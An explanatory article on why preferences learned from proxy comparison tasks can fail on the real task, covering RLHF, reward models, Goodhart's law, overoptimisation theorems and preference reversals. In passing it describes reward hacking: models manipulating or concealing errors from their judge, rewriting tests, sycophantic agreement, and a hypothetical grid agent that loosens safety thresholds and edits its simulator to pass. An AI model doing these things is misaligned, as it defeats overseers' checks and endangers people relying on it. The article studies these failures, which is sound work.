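# When preferences learned from proxy tasks fail to carry over to the real task

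## What is a proxy task, and how are preferences learned from one?

A proxy task is an easier activity that stands in for the real task, the one whose outcome people care about. AI developers use proxy tasks to learn what people want, because they can rarely repeat the real task thousands of times and wait for each result.

For example, developers might build software that summarises bridge inspection reports. In the real task, an official reads the summary instead of the report and then decides whether to close the bridge. To teach the software what a good summary is, the developers show people two summaries of the same report side by side and ask them to click on the better one. Each click produces a comparison label, a record of which of two options a person preferred. The developers are relying on transfer, meaning that a preference learned from the clicks should also rank summaries correctly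 for the official.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the clicking half of this case in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who, like the official, can read only the summary. The labellers (the people hired to compare) could see the post when they chose, and they didn't have to act on any summary. Before showing them the post, though, the researchers asked them to write down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader of the post might have missed.

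### Three uses of the term

Researchers use "proxy task" in three ways, which differ in what has to carry over.

In the bridge case, a proxy task is a labelling task that stands in for real use. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws the same contrast in tests of software that explains its recommendations. Participants saw photographs of plates of food and explanations from a simulated AI. In the actual decision-making task, they judged for themselves whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients, and in the proxy task they predicted what the AI would decide. Both tasks used the same plates, so a preference that transfers from the proxy task to the actual one holds even though the person is doing something different.

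A proxy task can also be a simple practice task that stands in for a harder one. For example, a person assembles a toy with four parts while a robot records the order in which they like to work. The robot then uses that order to help them build a machine with forty parts. The activity is nearly the same, but the robot has to apply the preference to objects and steps that weren't in the practice task.

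Elsewhere the term means a task that researchers set only to learn which features matter to a person. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give the example of a robot carrying a coffee mug, where a person may care about the mug's angle and its distance from their belongings. In one design, the person solves a task through a display that changes with the robot's current internal description of the scene. If they can still solve it, that description probably contains what they need. Nobody cares about the solution. What carries over is a list of relevant features, and the robot still has to learn how much each one counts. (Bobu and colleagues also apply the term to exercises that involve no person at all, such as training a network to reconstruct its own camera image.)

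### From a click to a policy

Between the labeller's click and the finished summariser there are four steps.

Elicitation is the procedure for asking a person about a preference or observing it. Suppose a labeller compares two summaries about a bridge. Summary A reads smoothly and says that the bridge is in fair condition, while summary B is clumsy but mentions a corroded bearing. A labeller who has a quota to meet and doesn't have to decide whether to close the bridge may well choose A. That choice is sincere, but it is wrong for the official who does have to decide. Stiennon and colleagues knew of a milder case from earlier work on summarisation, in which labellers and researchers had different notions of quality and the resulting summaries pleased only the labellers. They responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, their labellers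 then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which is about as high as could be expected given that the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. They did not measure how closely the researchers' own judgement matches that of a reader with a decision to make.

To infer people's preferences from their clicks, a learner, which here is a statistical procedure, needs an assumption about how preferences produce clicks. Suppose tired labellers tend to click the summary on the left. If the learner treats every click as a judgment of quality, it will overrate the summaries shown on the left. A false assumption of this kind is called misspecification.

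The labels cover some thousands of reports, and a model extends the preference to summaries that nobody has compared. Any difference between the cases it trained on and the cases it scores later is a distribution shift. About two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, but the larger of the two main models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on them also worked on news articles, where it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labellers agreed with each other. It did worse on summaries that a labeller had improved by shortening. Human judges chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

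Developers then optimise a policy, the system that writes the summaries, against the model by training or selecting it to score highly. If the scores favour length, they can expect long summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues did get longer ones. Length explained only part of their policy's success. After they controlled for it, people still preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, down about 5 percentage points.

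Any of these steps can go wrong while the others go well. If people click in a hurry, flawless inference yields an accurate model of their hurried clicks, which may not reflect what they prefer. A model can also fit every label it trained on and still misjudge a new kind of report. The last step is a little different, since optimising against a perfect model would do no harm, but it can turn a rare error into a common one. A flaw that affects one summary in ten thousand hardly matters until a policy starts producing that kind of summary every time.

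*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) similarly divides the process into four phases: collecting samples of behaviour, eliciting preferences, inferring a reward and optimising the policy. The phases form a loop, because each new policy supplies the samples for the next round of questions. The scheme doesn't treat generalisation to new cases separately, but it should, because good agreement with the collected labels is easy to mistake for generalisation.

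### Turning comparisons into scores

For the inference step, most researchers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score r, its reward, and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 about 73%, 2 about 88% and 3 about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The paper compares the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

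The formula can also be used to calculate scores from votes. If 73 of 100 labellers choose summary A over summary B, the gap between their scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. The 27 who chose B may have made a mistake or wanted something else from a summary, and the calculation treats both cases alike.

This method recovers only differences in reward. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so scores of 1 and 2 fit the labels exactly as well as 101 and 102. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by convention, shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. This limitation matters to the official because even when two summaries both omit the corroded bearing, one still wins the comparison. No number of such comparisons can establish that a summary is good enough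 to rely on without opening the report.

The formula also places all options on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2, so A must beat C 88% of the time, even if no one has ever compared them. This lets a learner get a lot out of few labels. But it also relies on the strong assumption that people's preferences are transitive, and Lambert points out that measured preferences may not be.

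### Reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to learn human preferences and train a model on them, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT. As Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparison labels and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

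A reward model gives each option a score that represents how much people want it. To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number. They seldom have many votes on the same pair, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, so training adjusts the scores to make the whole collection of labels as probable as possible. For each label, the training procedure computes a loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. If the model scores the chosen summary 2 points above the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen summary 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters much more strongly.

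In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries. The reward model was trained to predict which of two existing summaries people would pick, but here it is used to guide the writing of new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch can lead to worse policies. The survey also states the usually tacit assumption that the policy that is best by the learned score is also best by the true reward, meaning how well an option serves the person on the real task.

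Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n summaries of the same report, say 16, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The optimisation pressure comes from this selection and grows with n, because a larger batch is more likely to include a summary that the reward model overrates.

Researchers measure how much optimisation has taken place with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting distribution. Suppose the starting policy opens half its summaries with the bridge's overall rating and half with its defects. If training shifts the split to 90 and 10, the KL divergence for that one choice is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A shift to 99 and 1 gives about 0.64, and no shift gives 0. People often call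 the KL divergence a distance, but swapping the two distributions can change its value. Best-of-n also changes the distribution of summaries that users see, so researchers can place it on the same scale as reinforcement learning, which typically moves the distribution much further.

Most RLHF systems use the KL divergence as a brake as well. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy strays from where it started:

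R = r − β × ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one style of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. In their main runs they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.05, which makes the penalty small. A summary that the trained policy is 22,000 times more likely to produce than the starting policy loses only half a point of reward.

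### Goodhart's law

A brake is necessary because of a problem that the British economist Charles Goodhart described in a 1975 article on monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, drawing on earlier work by Keith Hoskin, gave the popular version in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

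Goodhart's own wording fits learned preferences better than the popular version of his law. In the bridge case, the regularity is that summaries with high scores tend to serve the official well, and the pressure is the search for high scores. His law therefore concerns the last step of the chain, where a policy is optimised. It does not cover the labeller who clicked on the smooth summary and missed the corroded bearing, because that label never tracked the official's needs, so there was no regularity to break down. The popular version obscures this distinction, and people often quote it against any poor measure.

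It is also too absolute. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of policies against an early reward model with increasing strength. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to labellers. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. This is called overoptimisation, which means optimising past the point where a higher proxy score brings a lower true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score only approximates the goal.

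The judges in that experiment were also labellers, so the collapse was observed on the proxy task. No one had yet used a summary to make a decision, and the point at which an official would have been worse off could come earlier or later than the collapse. Neither version of Goodhart's law helps to locate that point, because neither describes a mechanism, and the regularity can break in several ways, each with its own mathematics.

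## Why can optimising a good proxy harder make the result worse?

A proxy can rank most options correctly and still produce bad results once developers optimise a policy against it. Optimisation favours the options with the highest scores, which may be where the proxy is least reliable. The amount of harm depends on where the errors come from and how large they can get.

### Four ways for the link to break

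*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. Most of its examples come from teaching and public policy, but each mechanism has a counterpart in preference learning.

In the regressional variant, choosing a high score also means choosing a large error. A reward model's score for a summary reflects how good the summary is plus some error, perhaps because a tired labeller clicked on the wrong summary. The highest-scoring of a hundred summaries is probably good, but its score probably overstates how good it is.

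In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the options into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose labellers compared summaries of 20 to 50 words and tended to choose the longer one. A reward model may extend that trend to summaries of 500 words, which no official would read. The model may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

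The causal variant occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with value but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. If an unchanged policy writes 16 summaries, the longest may well be the most informative, because length still indicates content. Once training rewards length, the policy can add words without adding content, so length stops being a reliable sign of an informative answer.

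In the adversarial variant, another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. RLHF is similar because developers reward the policy for scoring highly, and it may find ways to do so that they never considered. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models weren't powerful enough for such strategies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that manipulate the judge scoring them, conceal errors from it or rewrite the tests they have to pass.

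A model's habit of agreeing with the user can involve more than one of these mechanisms. Users are often right, so ordinary answers that agree with them tend to be more accurate. Training that rewards agreement breaks this correlation, which is a causal failure. Enough of this training produces a policy that endorses claims more absurd than any the labellers saw, which is an extremal failure.

### Noise alone only shrinks the gain

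The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as

proxy = value + noise

Suppose that value and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy, their sum, then has variance 2, and its correlation with value is about 0.71. Value and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average noise accounts for half of any score above the mean.

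Best-of-n with n = 100 selects the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution, which lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation of the proxy is 1.41, so the winner scores about 3.5 on the proxy, and its expected true value is about 1.8. For the best of 10 the figures are 2.2 and 1.1, and for the best of 1,000 they are 4.6 and 2.3.

As n increases, the gap between score and value keeps growing, so developers who take the scores at face value will be more and more disappointed. But each increase still gives them a better answer, so noise of this kind can't explain why harder optimisation makes a result worse.

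This overestimate is also easy to correct on paper. *Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' theorem, which here means halving every score. The forecasts are then right on average, but the ranking stays the same, so the choice does too. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 1 implies an expected value of 1.5, whereas a score of 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 implies 2, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice.

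### A proxy that improves answers and then ruins them

Optimising a proxy harder eventually makes the result worse only if the proxy's errors are concentrated among the answers it scores highest. An appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes such a case, in which a policy can give only three answers to a question. For the bridge reports, these might be a full summary, a thin one, and a polished one that omits the corroded bearing. Acceptability is the probability that an answer is acceptable.

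| Answer | Probability under the starting policy | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Thin | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Slick | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Gans's proxy score gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the slick answer gets full marks. On the starting policy's output, this looks like a good proxy. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, higher than in the noise example, and it would rank the better answer first in 92% of random pairs of different answers. All its mistakes involve the slick answer, which the starting policy writes only once in fifty attempts.

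Best-of-n picks the slick answer whenever it appears in the batch, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It picks the thin answer only if all n answers are thin, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise, it picks the full answer.

| n | Chance that the slick answer wins | Expected proxy score | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
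| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Small batches help by filtering out thin answers. Nearly all of that benefit is gained by n = 4, and larger batches mostly raise the chance that a slick answer appears. From n = 19 onwards, users would be better off with the first answer the policy wrote. The proxy score keeps rising as n grows, so a developer who watched only that score would see no warning.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same effect. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy score and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Expected acceptability falls from 0.857 at β = 0.05 to 0.784 at β = 0.01 and 0.555 at β = 0.005. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only the slick answer and acceptability drops to 0.4.

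Correlation is a poor guide here because it describes all the options together, while only those with the highest proxy scores matter when n is large. A few bad options among them are enough to make optimisation worsen the result. Gans's example shows that this can happen with a proxy that looks excellent, but not how often it happens with real reward models, whose highest-scoring answers may be good.

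### When is a proxy safe to optimise at all?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising one reward can never lower the other, so developers can safely optimise either in place of the other.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

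The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine days out of ten. The proxy ranks the attic robot higher, with an average of 1 point to the other's 0.9, but the owner's true scores are 1 for the attic robot and 1.9 for the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally the case. Suppose the available policies include every small variation on some policy, in any direction. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward therefore has a single direction in which it rises fastest. If these directions differ at all, a policy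 that can vary freely can move in a direction that raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the choice to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent this.

With a finite list of policies, by contrast, every true reward has at least one useful unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy its ranking of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the frequencies with which the policies take each action must not all lie on a single line. Neither version guarantees that a developer's proxy is unhackable.

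The impossibility result applies to learned preferences. A language model chooses its words at random and training can shift their probabilities by tiny amounts, so its policies vary as freely as the result requires. A reward model trained on a finite set of labels is unlikely to rank all of these policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend validating a policy before deploying it.

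Hackability is weak evidence that a proxy will fail in practice. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never produce either policy. The definition also counts harmless reversals, where a policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that a catastrophic proxy can exist under any amount of misspecification, however small. But the proxy in the proof is contrived, and the paper predicts that natural proxies that meet a strong accuracy condition will be well aligned.

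In Gans's example, the proxy and true acceptability rank best-of-1 through best-of-4 in the same order, even though the two are hackable over the set of all policies. Whether optimising the proxy harder makes the result worse therefore depends a lot on which policies the optimisation passes through.

### Where the turn comes, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how the true reward changes as a proxy is optimised harder, using small simulated environments such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, took one as the true reward and blended the two to create proxies at various distances from it. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

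Skalse and colleagues summarise work by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand and found reward hacking in 5 out of 9 settings. Both figures depend on how the researchers made their proxies, and neither is an estimate for rewards learned from people, but they suggest that a downturn is common but not inevitable.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the turn geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Optimising the proxy means moving as far as possible in its direction.

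Suppose the true reward's direction is 30° from the proxy's. Inside the solid, the policy can move straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises 87% as fast as it would if the policy moved along the true reward's direction (the cosine of 30° is 0.87). Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to slide along it. If the slide is 70° from the proxy's direction, the proxy score still rises, but more slowly. The angle between the slide and the true reward's direction can be anything from 40° to 100°, and if it is more than 90°, the true reward falls while the proxy score rises.

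This picture yields a rule for stopping early. Developers need an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They follow the steepest path and stop as soon as the direction of travel is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction. Up to that point, every true reward within the limit is still rising. With θ = 30°, they would stop at 60°, before the slide in the example begins. The rule provably avoids the downturn, but it sometimes stops too soon. If the true reward had been 40° from the direction of the slide, it would have kept rising.

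For learned preferences, θ is hard to find because it is the angle between the reward model and the true reward, which developers usually can't observe. A limit based on the labellers' choices would measure the distance to the wrong target if labellers and users want different things. The space of a language model's policies is also far too large to map face by face. In practice, developers use a KL penalty or stop training early, with nothing like the same guarantee, and they have to find by experiment the point where further optimisation starts to make the result worse.

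### How bad can it get?

In Gans's example the loss is limited, because even the worst answer is acceptable 40% of the time. Several theorems give conditions under which the loss is much larger.

Optimising a proxy harder can make the result worse when the proxy leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

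Say the system starts with revenue and engagement each at 1 and diversity and well-being each at 7, for a total of 16. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, so it starts at 2. Shifting attention towards those two raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. Further shifts keep raising the proxy but lower the total. When revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two fall to 0, the proxy and the total are both about 14, which leaves the total lower than at the start.

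Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions utility eventually drops below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy omits and however the system optimises it:

- People want more of every attribute, and the attributes compete for limited resources.
- Any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns.
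- At least one omitted attribute can sink low enough.
- The proxy never changes.

A reward model can omit whatever labellers don't see or don't weigh. A click made within a minute gives no information about whether an official later closed the bridge. Attributes also compete for space in a short summary, where a sentence about the bearing displaces one that reads well. But the theorem covers only complete omission, which is rare because labellers reward some features that go along with the missing attribute. There is also a limit to how bad a summary can be, since the worst one hides every defect. Any greater loss comes from what people do after reading it.

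A proxy may also reward something it shouldn't. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy equals the true reward everywhere except at an intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that reaches the goal must then go a long time without reward, so it collects more proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever. Labellers could introduce this error by favouring a clip in which a robot picks up a key, when only opening the door matters.

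Optimising a proxy harder can also backfire when its rarest errors are very large. Such errors are improbable enough to ignore under a normal distribution, but not under a heavy-tailed one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the same sum of value and noise as above. They found that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the value has, proxy and value are negatively correlated among the top scores. The top-scoring option in a large batch then ranks first almost entirely because of error.

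*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) shows that a KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so that an error above a million occurs once in a trillion answers. A policy could behave as before 99.9% of the time and otherwise give an answer with an error that large. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.02. With normally distributed errors of variance 1, gaining 1,000 points through error alone would require a KL divergence of 500,000. If error and value are independent, the new policy's answers have the same average value as the old one's.

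The shape of the error in RLHF therefore has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring about those models. The independence assumption is less reassuring, because in Gans's example the errors fall on the worst answer and a light tail doesn't protect against that.

The most sweeping result concerns systems that can bring about a vast range of outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. They ask how much information about people's true reward the proxy must contain for the result to stay above a safety threshold, and derive a lower bound:

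information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where that average is highest. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. If the threshold is 0.5 and maximising the arbitrary reward achieves about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2,300 bits if p is one in a thousand, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. A comparison label supplies at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected could supply 2,300 bits but not 2.3 million.

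The model divides by p because knowing one safe outcome helps little if the agent can't reach it. The proxy has to rank enough safe outcomes highly that the agent can reach at least one of them in whatever environment it faces. In the same model, an agent that acts at random is harmless, much as a robot with an untrained controller just falls over. Marklund and colleagues imagine a capable coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

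The theorem assumes, however, that the true reward of one outcome contains no information about that of any other. Learned preferences are useful only because this is false. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to clusters of outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that such clustering helps little if similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances, but they leave richer kinds of generalisation as an open question. A reward model built from a language model has also learned much about what people want before it sees any label, so its information isn't limited by the number of labels. The bound is therefore a reason not to trust a fixed proxy over an open-ended range of outcomes, but it doesn't show that today's reward models fall short.

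A more encouraging companion theorem shows that, however little information the proxy contains, some limited amount of optimisation on some proxy with that much information will beat the best uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar model but sets separate limits on the number of comparisons and the distance the policy moves, to find how much true reward is achievable with a given number of comparisons.

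### Why an Atari game is more forgiving

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* had people compare clips, some of them from Atari games. Games like these mostly lack the conditions for the worst results, and the worst outcome is a lost game. Nearly everything that matters is on the screen, so labellers can see it and the proxy omits little. The agent has only a few joystick moves and the rules are fixed, which limits what it can bring about. These limits keep p high in Marklund and colleagues' bound and let a modest number of labels cover the situations a policy will reach.

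Optimising a proxy harder can still make the result worse in a game with these features. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues holds in any finite environment, and Karwowski and colleagues found downturns in grids far simpler than an Atari game. Skalse and colleagues also point to many examples of reward-model hacking that Ibarz and colleagues reported in Atari in 2018, including runs where the true score rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. Researchers could see the collapse because they could compare the learned reward with the game's own score.

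The loss from summarising a bridge report happens later and elsewhere, when an official relies on the summary, and no running score shows that it has begun. The task still looks similarly closed because one document goes in and a short text comes out.

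## Do people prefer the same things on the proxy task as on the real one?

A reward model learns what people prefer when they compare answers. If they want something else when they use the answers, the model is wrong before anyone optimises against it, and more labels of the same kind won't help. Buçinca and colleagues tested the same two designs on a proxy task and on the real task, and found that most people preferred one design on the proxy task and the other on the real one.

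### The same plates of food, opposite preferences

In both designs, a simulated AI explained its verdict on whether a plate of food was high in fat. One design showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised and left people to infer the fat content from them. On the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions, and 62% preferred the photographs. On the real task, another 65 people used the AI's advice to judge for themselves whether the plates were high in fat, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists.

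Buçinca and colleagues asked participants on the proxy task which AI they would rather work with if they had to assess the fat content of food, so the participants were predicting what they would want on the real task. Labellers who compare summaries on behalf of an official make the same kind of prediction.

On the real task, people liked the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. For the quarter of plates that the AI got wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar for the two designs, at 78% and 81%. People can improve on the AI's advice only by catching its mistakes. Overall, people who saw explanations answered 74% of questions correctly, while the AI alone would have scored 75%.

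People's preferences on the proxy task therefore didn't predict which design users would like on the real one, but they happened to favour the design that helped users catch mistakes. A developer who had asked users on the real task would have built the other design. Preferences from the real task can also mislead, since people can't mark a design down for mistakes they never notice.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preference flipped because the tasks demand different amounts of attention. People on the proxy task had to study the AI's explanations to predict its decisions, and 61% of them said that the ingredient lists took more thought. On the real task, people judging plates could skip the explanation and take the AI's advice, so a list may have made the AI look competent without requiring any effort from them.

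A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, which pushed them to pay attention to the explanations, and eight of them preferred the photographs. But most of the eleven were graduate students, whereas the online participants came from a crowdwork site, so the difference may be due to who took part.

The flip is unlikely to be due to chance. The share preferring photographs fell by 25 percentage points, about three and a half times the standard error, and the main results held when Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments. The cause is less certain, because the tasks differed in more than attention. For example, only people doing the proxy task saw each plate's true fat content. The experiments also cover only one topic and two designs, so developers can't use them to estimate how often a flip will occur.

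### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Psychologists had found a similar flip half a century earlier, in a case where the options stayed the same and only the question changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
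| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If a person attaches a single value to each bet, the bet they chose should also get the higher price. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness can't explain this, because careless errors would go in both directions, and few students ever chose a long shot and then priced the safe bet higher.

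Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust down. Starting from $16 leads to a higher price than starting from $4. A choice offers no such starting point, so other features of the bets count for more. Their second experiment supports this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students priced the long shot higher, but the number who chose it did not rise. When the long shot's possible loss was larger, fewer students chose it, but the prices they gave it did not change.

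Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money without placing a bet. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein described such a case to a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three, yet priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She offered to sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buy that back for 401. He would end up 149 points poorer with no bet to play. The student saw the problem and said he might change something. But he didn't feel 399 was a fair price for the long shot, and he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet.

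In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott set out to explain such reversals away. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and participants' suspicion that the earlier experimenters, who were psychologists, might be deceiving them. In their own experiments, the reversals persisted and were, if anything, more common among participants who played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

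The effect also occurs outside bets. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people about two road safety programmes for a country with 600 road deaths a year. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose X, which would save 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Others saw the same figures with one missing, such as the cost of X, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Nearly all of their answers implied that Y was better at the original costs, and so that $614,000 per extra life was too much.

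Tversky and colleagues argue that choosing leads people to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute (in this case, lives), while filling in a number makes them weigh the two attributes against each other.

AI developers also have to decide how to ask labellers for their preferences. Comparing two summaries is like choosing between bets, while scoring a single summary or giving it a thumbs-up is more like pricing one. If labellers weigh accuracy more heavily in one procedure and readability in the other, the same people's answers will produce two different reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each option a single score, so it can't represent this disagreement.

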